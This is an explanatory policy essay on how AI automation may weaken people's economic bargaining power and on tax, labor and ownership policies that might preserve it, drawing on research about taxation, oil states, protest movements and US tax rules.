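# Policy tools for keeping human economic bargaining power as AI automates labor

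## How work gives people bargaining power

Economic leverage, or bargaining power, is the ability to win concessions because the other side would lose something it needs if you withdrew. Most adults have a little of it because employers need their work and governments need the taxes it generates. If AI systems do the same work more cheaply, people may lose some of this leverage, and society may lose a check on AI deployers, the companies and states that use AI at scale in place of human work or alongside it.

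The policies that might preserve this leverage fall into four groups: taxes on automation, employment protection together with collective bargaining, wage subsidies, and shared ownership of capital. Supporters often defend them as ways to protect people's incomes, but protecting an income is different from protecting the power to refuse. Someone who lives comfortably on a generous state benefit may still have nothing to withhold except a vote if the government decides to halve it.

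### Four things people can withhold

Work is the most direct. A strike stops production, and an employer who expects one may raise pay before it happens. Often nobody has to organize anything. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens to ordinary people once AI can replace their labor, point to the stock options, free meals and laundry service at Silicon Valley firms. Programmers got these because they had scarce skills and could leave for a competitor. (A footnote adds that this was true at least until AI got better at programming.)

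States also depend on people for taxes. According to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Most of the rest comes from people's wages and purchases. Collecting taxes also takes people's cooperation. States rely on widespread voluntary compliance even for basic functions because constant coercion is impractical, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence without any sudden AI takeover.

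People also have bargaining power as customers. Consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP, so what households want largely determines what firms make, and people can use this power deliberately by boycotting a firm. But most households spend what they earn, so a person who loses her wage also loses most of her influence as a customer, and she pays less tax. The power people have as customers and taxpayers therefore depends heavily on having paid work.

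Finally, governments rely on officials, police officers and soldiers to carry out their decisions, and these people can stall or refuse. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian governments need human agents for their security services. A government that badly mistreats the population it recruits these agents from risks losing their cooperation. Few people work in these jobs, but their refusal matters most when a government wants to use force on its own citizens. The historical evidence on how far this has restrained rulers is mixed.

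### The substitute cost

Suppose an employer pays a worker $30 an hour for work that is worth $80 an hour to the employer and that nobody else can do. If she walks out, the employer saves $30 in wages but loses $80 worth of work, so each hour of her absence costs the employer $50. The employer has reason to take her demands seriously to avoid that loss.

Suppose AI can do a worker's task for $20 an hour, which is called the substitute cost. If the worker asks for $30, the employer can replace her and save $10 an hour. If she strikes, the employer bears only the cost of switching to AI, which includes installing it, checking its work and dealing with whatever goes wrong in the first few weeks.

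That trouble is worth something to her. Say switching costs $6,000 and the employer spreads the cost over 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That adds $3 an hour, so she can hold out for roughly $23. In general the highest wage she can demand is about

*w* = *c* + *S*/*H*

where *c* is the substitute cost, *S* the one-off cost of switching and *H* the number of hours over which the employer spreads it. The $80 has dropped out of the formula. Once a substitute exists, it no longer matters how valuable the task is or how well she does it. If the price of the AI falls to $5, her ceiling falls to $8.

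The wage also has a floor, which is the least she would accept given her savings, her benefits and what she could earn elsewhere. Bargaining happens between the floor and the ceiling. If she can get $25 from another firm, she will turn down $23 and leave. A higher floor makes it easier for her to refuse an offer, but it doesn't increase what the employer loses when she does.

Work that complements AI escapes this cap, at least for a while. For example, an engineer who used to produce two sets of drawings a week might now check twenty that AI has drafted, because each set still needs a competent reviewer. If she stays home for a week, she delays twenty projects instead of two, so she has more leverage. This holds only if AI can't do the checking and few other people can. The cheapest replacement sets the cap, whether it is a machine or a person, and engineers who no longer draft will be looking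 for checking work.

Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the fraction of tasks that AI cannot do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. One reason to expect this pattern is that everyone AI displaces competes for the remaining tasks. The model assumes full automation, so it is not evidence that full automation will happen. But it suggests that rising wages in the early years would be weak evidence that wages will hold up later.

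### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

The larger worry is that the substitute cost could fall below a living wage for almost every task. Earlier machines took over narrow jobs such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may break this pattern because it could compete across nearly all cognitive work, including much of the work displaced people would otherwise move into.

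One argument is that economies and states serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these systems can't run without people, so they have to keep them fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been present. As AI automates labor, competition weakens this dependence on people. A firm that insists on human staff pays more and moves more slowly than its rivals, and a state that does so risks falling behind other states. Firms and workers who expect automation invest less in human skills, which makes people easier to replace. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying for more of it. All of this can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying anyone.

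"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of lost economic power. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps richer than now, through investments or government payments, but they have less and less say over the economy, even though GDP might be growing fast. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop supplying goods for customers with so little money.

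A basic income could prevent the absolute kind but leave the relative kind untouched, and might even make it worse. If citizens depend on the state for their income and the state no longer depends on their taxes, then in the paper's words the state has "gained economic leverage over humans". This is the strongest reason for treating income and bargaining power separately.

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can threaten the organizations' hold on power by voting or revolting. The intelligence curse occurs when the first reason disappears. States and companies that earn their money from AI lose the incentive to invest in people, much as a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its people's work, has little financial reason to build schools.

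One objection is that some jobs will survive because people want a human to do them. Most parents, for example, would prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine accept that this demand exists but ask who would pay for it once educated workers bring the state no revenue and parents have no wages. Their reply seems to give too little weight to politics. Voters who want schools can insist on them for as long as their votes count, so much depends on whether political power outlasts economic power. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, are pessimistic about that for a different reason. They expect a loss in the value of labor to raise inequality, which would give the rich more political influence and so make inequality harder to reduce. Drago and Laine grant, in *The Intelligence Curse*, that culture and institutions have a lot of inertia and that incentives do not settle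 the outcome.

The two accounts agree on most of the mechanism but disagree about who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly describe states and companies that humans still run, at least for a while, and that no longer need the rest of the population. Kulveit and colleagues think owners and officials could also lose much of their power to AI systems, because AI work may happen too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. They also worry about culture, which Drago and Laine discuss less.

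Whether anyone holds the power affects which policies look promising. If a small group does, rules that bind that group, or shares in what it owns, could help a lot, but if nobody is really in control, a shareholder's vote may have little effect. Drago and Laine want to build technology that keeps people economically useful, alongside better institutions and less concentrated control of AI. They distrust abundance as a solution and tell readers to worry about "the long-run stability of any arrangement where you have no power". Kulveit and colleagues call for measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human control and studying how to align whole societies, but they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

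### US labor share and employment in 2026

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, while the rest goes to owners of capital. In the United States it was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had held between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a report on a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) says 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 below half.

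AI did not cause most of this fall, which came before today's AI systems existed. The chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the official share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. The latest drop came because output grew faster than wages, according to Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026). However, Phillips thinks workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly over the past five years.

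The November 2026 jobs figures are odd but not alarming. US employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment fell because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Retirement, lower immigration and discouragement could each cause that, and the headline figures don't show how much each contributed. Rainey quotes one economist who called the report "awesomely strong" on the grounds that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Monthly figures also vary widely, with a loss of 156,000 jobs in February followed by a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

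Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far. According to IANS's *US* (2026), another report on the speech, he credited AI with raising some workers' productivity and creating new occupations. He also saw signs that AI is replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones.

Still, employment is a poor measure of bargaining power. The worker in the example who settles for $23 keeps her job, so the unemployment rate doesn't change. Pay is a better measure. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, so real wages fell at a time of low unemployment, when workers would normally be able to push them up. Weakening bargaining power would have this effect, but so would an ordinary bout of inflation, and one year's figures aren't enough to show which is responsible.

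### Three questions to ask of any tool

Does the policy raise the ceiling by making it more expensive for the deployer to do without people? A charge of $15 on each hour of AI work would raise the substitute cost in the example from $20 to $35, making the worker who asks for $30 cheaper again. A rule that made switching slow or expensive would raise the other term in the formula, the switching cost.

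A policy can strengthen people's bargaining power by giving them resources that the deployer does not control. These resources help determine the minimum people can fall back on and how long they can hold out. Savings and a union's strike fund qualify. A hardship fund that the employer runs does not, and neither does a benefit that a government pays at its discretion if that government is the deployer.

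Legislatures can revoke people's protections by repealing laws, and companies can do so by rewriting contracts. A protection is most at risk if people win it while others still need their work, but must defend it after that need has gone. Economists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a promise is not credible if whoever made it will later have both the power and the motive to break it. For example, a monthly cash payment out of the general budget raises the minimum income, leaves the maximum unchanged, and lasts only until a government decides to spend the money on something else.

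## Whether dependence on workers and taxpayers restrains the powerful

The case for protecting bargaining power depends on the historical claim that rulers and employers treat people better when they need them. If the claim is false, losing economic leverage matters less than Drago, Laine, Kulveit and their colleagues fear, and governments could concentrate on protecting incomes.

Many scholars of democracy accept some version of the claim that dependence on workers and taxpayers restrains the powerful. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews their work and concludes that rulers often shared power because they needed soldiers for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars and, later, educated workers for industry. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, shares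 Drago and Laine's worry that elites would stop investing in people they no longer need, and adds that elites would have no reason to support a basic income either. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

Rulers who extended rights usually had several reasons at once, so their motives are hard to establish from history. Taxation is the only part of the claim that researchers have tested with a randomized experiment.

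### Taxing people for the first time

Kananga is a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. When the national government redrew the provinces in 2015, the provincial government in Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory and, according to its finance minister, 40% of its revenue. To make up the loss, it decided to collect a property tax that almost nobody had ever paid. Working with the economist Jonathan Weigel, the government randomly chose which neighborhoods collectors would visit first. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) compares 356 neighborhoods.

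In the neighborhoods randomly chosen for the campaign, collectors went door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for the median household. Elsewhere, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and hardly anyone did. The campaign raised compliance from 0.1% to 11.6%. One in five properties in both groups of neighborhoods had received a flier about the tax, so the comparison mostly captures the effect of being registered and asked to pay, rather than of just hearing about the campaign.

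The government later held town hall meetings on taxes and spending, and put a box in the city center where people could leave anonymous evaluations of its performance. Residents of taxed neighborhoods were about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a meeting or leave an evaluation. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, counting the motorcycle taxi and the lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors came, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

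Two things could explain why people engage more with a state that has just started taxing them. On the bargaining reading, the demand for tax gives them something to withhold, so they can offer to pay in return for better roads. On the signal reading, a collector at the door suggests that the state has become more capable and will soon have money to spend, which makes it worth trying to influence. People would then engage whether or not their own $2 in tax mattered.

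Weigel favored the signaling explanation in *No participation without taxation?*, an earlier account written for a World Bank blog, because both payers and non-payers in taxed neighborhoods participated more than people elsewhere. Weigel's later paper favors bargaining. People who lived across the street from a taxed neighborhood could watch the collectors at work, yet they participated no more than other untaxed residents. Households that collectors visited several times should have received a stronger signal, but they participated no more than households visited once. Participation was associated with having a taxpayer number, and 86% of the participants in taxed neighborhoods had not paid. This fits bargaining, since anyone who pays first gives up her leverage for the year. At the meetings, the most common remarks tied taxes to better government. One resident complained that the government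 was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?"

Some evidence also supports the signal reading. People in taxed neighborhoods came to believe that the government knew more about taxpayers and collected more from them, and participation rose more in places where the state had previously had little presence. Some people who had already paid also took part, although they had nothing left to withhold. Weigel concludes that bargaining fits the evidence best, but that both mechanisms could have contributed.

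The two readings have different implications if AI companies pay the taxes and citizens don't. If bargaining explains Kananga, the leverage goes to whoever pays. A government that relied on revenue from a few AI companies would have to listen to them, because they could threaten to move or stop investing. They would also have good reason to use that leverage. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's computing needs have already concentrated capital and given the technology sector a stronger interest in capturing its regulators. If the signal explains Kananga, citizens might stay politically active, since a government rich in AI revenue would be worth influencing, but they would have no payments to withhold if it refused them. Taxing AI therefore may not preserve citizens' bargaining power. The tax could fund excellent public services while making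 the government less dependent on the people who use them.

The experiment has limits. It measured what citizens did, and Weigel wrote in the blog post that whether their participation leads to a more accountable government remained to be studied. The provincial government was autocratic in practice, the country's elections were canceled in 2016 and 2017, and the tax brought in just under 5% of provincial revenue. The experiment also studied the effects of starting a tax rather than ending one. People who stop paying taxes after paying them all their lives might keep making demands, perhaps for a generation.

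### Oil revenue and democracy

Oil-rich states come closer to the situation people worry AI will create, because their governments can have plenty of money without taxing their citizens much. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He gave each state a democracy score from 0 to 10 and tested whether its oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for the state's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, its OECD membership, and the year.

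States that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic. Relying on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a state's democracy score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory of the rentier state well, because farming employs many people and its revenue mostly goes to private sellers rather than directly to the government.

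Ross then looked for the mechanism. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and controlling for this shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Controlling for government spending, a rough measure of patronage, shrank it by 7%, and military spending by 6%. Low taxes therefore seem to explain some of oil's harm to democracy, but most of it remains unexplained. The tax effect appeared after one year but disappeared when Ross allowed two or three. Weigel measured outcomes at most about 13 months after tax collection, so the two results are compatible, and neither shows that taxing people makes them permanently more assertive.

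There is a more basic problem with comparing countries. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences are older than the oil industry. In simplified form, Ross estimated

*democracy* = *a* + *b* × *oil* + *controls*

with the same constant *a* for every country. If oil states had authoritarian traditions that the controls miss, *b* will wrongly put the blame on oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this criticism and collected data going back to 1800. They gave each country its own constant, a method called country fixed effects. The constant absorbs everything about a country that doesn't change, so the comparison is between Venezuela in years of high oil income and Venezuela in years of low oil income. Done this way, they found no tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Ross had run into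 the same difficulty ten years earlier. A footnote in the 2001 article says that oil loses its statistical significance once each country has its own constant.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using Haber and Menaldo's data and kept the fixed effects, but let the effect of oil change around 1980. They found no strong evidence that oil held back democratization before then, but a strong effect afterwards. The raw rates show the same break. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if only larger producers are counted.

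Andersen and Ross attribute the date to a change in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them, and rulers began to receive the money. The earlier data add less than they seem to, since no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918. Andersen and Ross also criticize Haber and Menaldo for taking comfort in most resource-rich states becoming more democratic over time, because countries without oil democratized further and faster.

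The reply is fairly convincing because it uses the critics' method and gives a reason for the break. But a lot else changed in world politics around 1980, so the timing can't prove that nationalization was the cause.

If Andersen and Ross are right, a country's wealth matters less than whether its government can collect that wealth without its people's help. A state that owned the leading AI companies, or lived on taxes from them, would resemble an oil-producing state that has nationalized its industry. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid that problem, but it would give the companies the money and the influence that comes with it.

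The dispute, though, is mostly about whether autocracies become democracies, and much less about whether democracies decay. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reports that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Carvalho expects that a few companies in Silicon Valley and China could dominate AI worldwide. The oil evidence applies more directly to China, where AI revenue might help an authoritarian government survive, than to the United States.

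### Workers' protests and democratization

Evidence about workers comes from mass protest. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, collected data on opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006 and recorded which social group dominated each. Democracy was most likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers. This result held when they tested other explanations, while the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. The link between these urban movements and democracy was stronger in urban societies and in recent decades.

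In a summary for general readers, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), they compare two countries from the Arab Spring of 2011. The coalition that steered Tunisia's transition to democracy included organized labor. Egypt's movement drew mainly on middle-class professionals in the cities, and the country went back to autocracy. (Tunisia's democracy did not last either. In 2021 its president suspended parliament and began to rule by decree.)

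Industrial workers can stop production, but Dahlum and colleagues put more weight on their ability to coordinate through unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties. Farming societies depend on peasants for nearly everything, yet peasant-led movements rarely produced democracy. Dahlum and colleagues suggest that peasants may have lacked the power to change the regime or the motivation to build a democracy. Either way, the country's need for their work wasn't enough. Factory workers, by contrast, were concentrated in one place and could all stop work at once. If automation eliminates jobs in large, unionized workplaces first, people could lose much of their collective leverage while employers still need a lot of human labor.

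Causation could run the other way, with workers joining a movement in large numbers because they can see that the government is about to fall. It is also hard to tell how much of a strike's power comes from stopping work and how much comes from gathering a crowd. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, argue that the Bolshevik Revolution of 1917 made elites in other countries take the threat of revolution more seriously, and that they responded by giving urban workers shorter hours and larger social programs. These elites feared losing power altogether, which is worse than losing a few weeks' output.

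If democracy arose mainly because elites feared revolt, people could keep some leverage after losing their jobs, at least while governments still need human soldiers and police to stop a revolt. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, but much of the evidence in that review concerns private gun ownership, which tells us little about general strikes or mass protests. A stronger reason for doubt is that many transitions to democracy, and most of the lasting ones, came through cooperation between elites and the people they had excluded. Workers' leverage may have mattered in those negotiations too, but a dataset of protest movements won't measure it.

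*Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 1,452 mass movements from 1789 to 2019, including who took part and what tactics they used. These data may soon help researchers determine whether movements led by workers succeed because they can strike or because they are well organized.

### When valuable labor invites force

An employer who badly needs someone's work can pay her more or try to stop her from leaving. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century and made workers scarce. In 1351 the English Parliament responded by ordering laborers to work at the wages they had earned before the plague. The attempt eventually failed, and serfdom died out across most of western Europe. In much of eastern Europe, where labor was also scarce, landlords tied peasants more tightly to the land over the next few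 centuries.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), built a model that can produce both outcomes. The employer in their model can spend money on force as well as on wages. Simplified, a worker stays if

*v* ≥ *u* − *g*

where *v* is what the job is worth to her after subtracting the effort, *u* is what she could get elsewhere, and *g* is the harm the employer can do to her if she leaves. Suppose another firm would give her $25 an hour. Her employer would normally have to match that. But if the employer can make leaving cost her the equivalent of $10 an hour, she will stay for $15. It is then worth the employer's while to spend anything up to $10 an hour on intimidating her.

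In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers demand more effort and use more force to get it when workers' output becomes more valuable, and they use less force when workers have better options elsewhere. A labor shortage can raise the value of output and improve workers' options at the same time. In the model, it increases coercion only if it raises the price of what workers produce by more than it improves their options. A peasant who could run away to a growing town had some protection, but one who lived far from any town, among landlords who returned each other's runaways, had very little.

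This complicates the picture of a wage that moves between a floor and a ceiling. Making people more valuable to an employer raises the ceiling, but if they can't walk away, it also raises the employer's gain from trapping them. The risk could grow when AI has replaced many workers but not all of them. For example, if most other office and technical jobs had gone, the technicians who keep data centers running would be very valuable and have nowhere else to go. The model predicts the most coercion under these conditions. In a modern economy, it would probably take milder forms than serfdom, such as strike bans in essential services, noncompete contracts, or visas that tie workers to one employer.

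Income support also protects bargaining power more than it first seemed to. A benefit that an employer can't take away improves a worker's outside option, which makes her harder to coerce as well as harder to underpay.

Full automation would mostly remove the danger of forced labor, because nobody needs to force people to do work that a machine does more cheaply. But employers would also have no reason to make concessions to workers.

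### Pensioners, Norway and political resistance

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to this argument. Most no longer work and many pay little income tax, yet politicians in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers and broadly agree on what they want from the government. So votes can protect people who have no labor to withhold, which counts against the gloomier accounts of AI.

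But pensioners live in societies that run on other people's work. Younger people support pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and partly because they would otherwise have to support their parents themselves. A government that canceled an election to escape pensioners' votes would also face opposition from those younger people, including the officials and soldiers it relies on. Other people's leverage therefore helps protect the electoral system that pensioners benefit from. Nobody knows how well that system would hold up if nearly everyone, like pensioners, no longer worked.

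Pensioners' power also has limits. During its debt crisis, Greece cut pensions repeatedly from 2010 onward, despite angry protests by pensioners, because it needed loans and its lenders demanded savings. The government often put lenders, whose money it couldn't do without, ahead of voters.

The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are probably the closest examples of populations supported by the state. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar have enjoyed generous benefits but had a limited say in government. Not all of this should be attributed to oil. Ross found that being on the Arabian Peninsula was associated with a democracy score 3.7 points lower regardless of oil, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by about 60%. Oil and the region overlap so heavily that their effects are hard to separate.

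Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It ranked sixteenth on Ross's list of the most oil-reliant states, between Syria and Iran, yet it is one of the world's most secure democracies. The model predicts that oil harms democracy less in rich countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, an oil find worth $10 billion a year would lower the country's score on the democracy scale by 0.93 points. At an average income of $8,000, the drop would be only 0.16 points, and large finds seem to do no visible harm in countries as rich as Norway. Norway also had free elections and strong unions long before it struck oil in the late 1960s, and it later put its oil revenue into a public fund.

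Norway is good evidence that established institutions can keep control of an oil windfall, which is encouraging for countries that are already democracies. But Norwegians kept working, and their government still depends on their wage taxes and on their labor as nurses, engineers and soldiers. AI could bring in a windfall while removing that dependence, and no country has experienced this.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes the broader criticism that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the decline. People in these scenarios slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies notice what is happening and fight over it, which can change how they use a technology. Even Carvalho, who is far from optimistic, says that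 the industrial revolution caused so much upheaval that every advanced economy built a welfare state to head off socialist revolution.

None of the evidence on taxes, oil or protest shows a rich democracy losing its political freedoms because its citizens had lost their economic importance. Economic loss might provoke people to use their political power rather than deprive them of it. How much they can achieve will depend on when they act. The most successful movements of the twentieth century had many members who could strike, and unions to coordinate them. Opposition to AI will have the same advantages if it builds while most people still work and pay taxes. Once the jobs have gone, people will have to rely on their votes and on the willingness of soldiers and police to disobey orders.

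## The tax difference between hiring a person and buying a machine

In the United States, the government usually collects more tax when an employer hires a person than when the employer buys a machine to do the same job. This makes the machine a cheaper substitute, which lowers the most a worker can demand. A neutral tax system would treat the two alike. This is the mildest way to tax automation, and people who dislike a special robot tax can consistently support it.

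### Payroll taxes and write-offs

Most US employees and their employers together pay 15.3% of wages in payroll tax, which funds public pensions and health care for older people. Employees also pay income tax. Nobody pays either tax on a machine's work. The machine's owner pays tax on the profit it brings in, but can subtract the machine's cost from that profit.

That deduction is worth more the sooner a company can take it. Suppose a company buys a machine for $100,000. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting the full price immediately saves the company $21,000. If it has to spread the deduction over ten years in equal parts, and money earns 5% a year, the saving is worth only about $17,000 on the day of purchase. An immediate deduction therefore works like a 4% discount on the machine. In effect, the government pays 21% of the price and later takes 21% of the earnings, so the corporate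 tax no longer discourages the purchase. A company that borrows the money can deduct the interest too, which can turn the tax into a subsidy.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, summarized these rules as two effective tax rates. For labor, they compared what an employer spends on a worker with what the worker receives, counting a dollar of benefits as worth 65 cents to the worker. The rate was 25.5%, or up to 33.5% if they included the public benefits people lose by taking a job. For equipment and software, they compared what an investment earns before tax with what investors keep after tax. That rate fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and more generous write-offs caused about half of the drop. It fell again to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

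The true gap may be smaller. Part of the payroll tax buys workers a future pension, so counting all of it as a tax probably overstates the burden on labor. The Congressional Budget Office has also published higher estimates of the tax rate on capital. It used the official corporate tax rate, which most companies don't pay in full, and left out the special write-offs because Congress might not extend them.

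The special write-offs for equipment, known as bonus depreciation, began as a temporary stimulus in the early 2000s, when companies could immediately deduct an extra 30% of the price of new equipment. The 2017 reform raised this to 100% through 2022, after which it fell by 20 percentage points a year, to 40% at the start of 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 permanently restored the 100% write-off for equipment bought after January 19, 2025. It also let companies immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States, including software development, which they had been spreading over five years. An AI company can now immediately deduct the cost of both its servers and its US programmers' salaries.

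Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that a better tax system would raise employment by 4.02%, but that system taxes capital well above labor, at 26.65% compared with 18.22%, because they think problems in the job market already keep employment too low. Equal rates would be a smaller change and would probably create fewer jobs. Even the full reform raises the labor share by only 0.78 percentage points, compared with a fall of 7 points in private business between 1980 and 2017. The calculation also assumes that people wouldn't save and invest much less if capital taxes rose. Many economic models assume they would, although Acemoglu and colleagues still find that US taxes are biased against labor when they make saving considerably more sensitive to tax.

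### A $60,000 employee and her replacement

If an employee costs her employer $60,000 a year, including benefits and payroll tax, an effective tax rate of 25.5% leaves her with the equivalent of $44,700. Most of the rest goes to the government.

A machine that can do her job costs $280,000. Its yearly cost, which is her substitute cost, is

*c* = *P* × (*d* + *r*/(1 − *t*))

where *P* is the price, *d* the share of its value the machine loses each year, *r* the return investors require after tax, and *t* the effective tax rate on that return. If the machine loses 15% of its value a year and investors require 5%, it would cost $56,000 a year without any tax, made up of $42,000 in lost value and $14,000 for the investors. At a tax rate of 5%, the investors need about $14,700 before tax to end up with $14,000. The machine then costs $56,700, and the employer saves $3,300 a year by replacing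 her.

If the government taxed the machine's return at 25.5%, the same rate as her work, the investors would need $18,800 before tax, and the machine would cost $60,800. Employing her would then cost $800 less than using the machine, so she would keep her job.

The government could also remove the difference by cutting the tax on her work to 5%. The machine would still cost $56,700, but she could take home the same $44,700 while costing her employer only $47,100. The two reforms have very different effects on the most she can demand, leaving aside the cost of switching:

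| | Most the employer will pay | What she keeps of it |
|---|---|---|
| Current rates | $56,700 | $42,300 |
| Machine's return taxed at 25.5% | $60,800 | $45,300 |
| Her work taxed at 5% | $56,700 | $53,900 |

Cutting the tax on her work raises what she could keep by nearly four times as much as taxing the machine does, because the machine tax falls only on the investors' return, which is a small part of the machine's cost. But if the government made the same cut for everyone, it would lose about four-fifths of what it collects from wages. She might not get the whole benefit either, since her employer could use the tax cut as a reason to pay her less.

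Some supporters of robot taxes want a stronger kind of neutrality. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, say a robot tax should bring the rate on automated labor close to the rate on human labor. If that means taxing the machine's whole yearly cost like a wage, roughly as Bill Gates has suggested, the machine would cost $75,200 a year and the worker's job would be much safer. The usual objection is that most of a machine's cost goes to the people who built it, and their wages have already been taxed. That objection will weaken if AI systems and robots do more of the building.

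### Cheaper equipment and factory jobs

The example assumes that the employer buys the machine to replace someone. Companies also buy machines to expand, and then they may need more people.

In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) used confidential census data from 1997 to 2011 to study how bonus depreciation affected US factories. The policy is worth most to factories that would otherwise have to deduct the cost of their equipment slowly, so the researchers compared the third of factories that benefited most with the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends before the policy began. By 2011, capital at the factories that benefited most had risen 7.8% relative to the others, and employment had risen 9.5%. Employment of production workers, whom new machines might seem most likely to replace, rose 11.5%.

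Roughly 90% of the extra demand for production workers came from growth, as lower costs led the plants to produce more and use about 10% more of every input. The rest seems to have come from new equipment making these workers more useful to the plants.

The workers gained jobs but not higher pay, and there is little sign that they gained bargaining power. Average earnings at the plants fell by 2.7%, which Curtis and colleagues attribute to the plants hiring more young and less educated people. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 1.7%. The policy also increased investment more at plants where labor was cheaper, judging by how unionized the plants were and whether state law limited unions' power to collect fees.

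The study can't show how many jobs the policy created nationally, because some of the growth may have reduced employment at plants that benefited less. Its findings are also compatible with the argument that US taxes favor machines too much. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that tax cuts for capital can create jobs, but calculate that tax cuts for labor would have created many more. The version of bonus depreciation in the 2017 reform was expected to cost $285 billion over ten years, which could have paid for a substantial cut in payroll taxes.

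Opponents of higher taxes on machinery think they would hurt the workers they are meant to help. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, warns in *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) that they would significantly slow wage growth. Acemoglu and colleagues worry about machines that displace workers without making anyone much more productive, and self-checkout is a common example. The Tax Foundation replies in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* that this overlooks the useful things cashiers can do once they no longer run the checkout. That is a good reply as long as the store or another employer has work for them that a machine can't do more cheaply.

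### South Korea's "robot tax"

South Korea has more industrial robots per worker than any other country, partly because its government helped pay for them. From 2002, companies that bought automation equipment could take a percentage of the price off their tax bill, on top of the usual depreciation. In 2018 the government cut this credit from 5% to 3% for medium-sized companies and from 3% to 1% for large ones, but kept it at 7% for small ones. The change reduced a subsidy, though the press called it a robot tax, as in Yoon's *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*.

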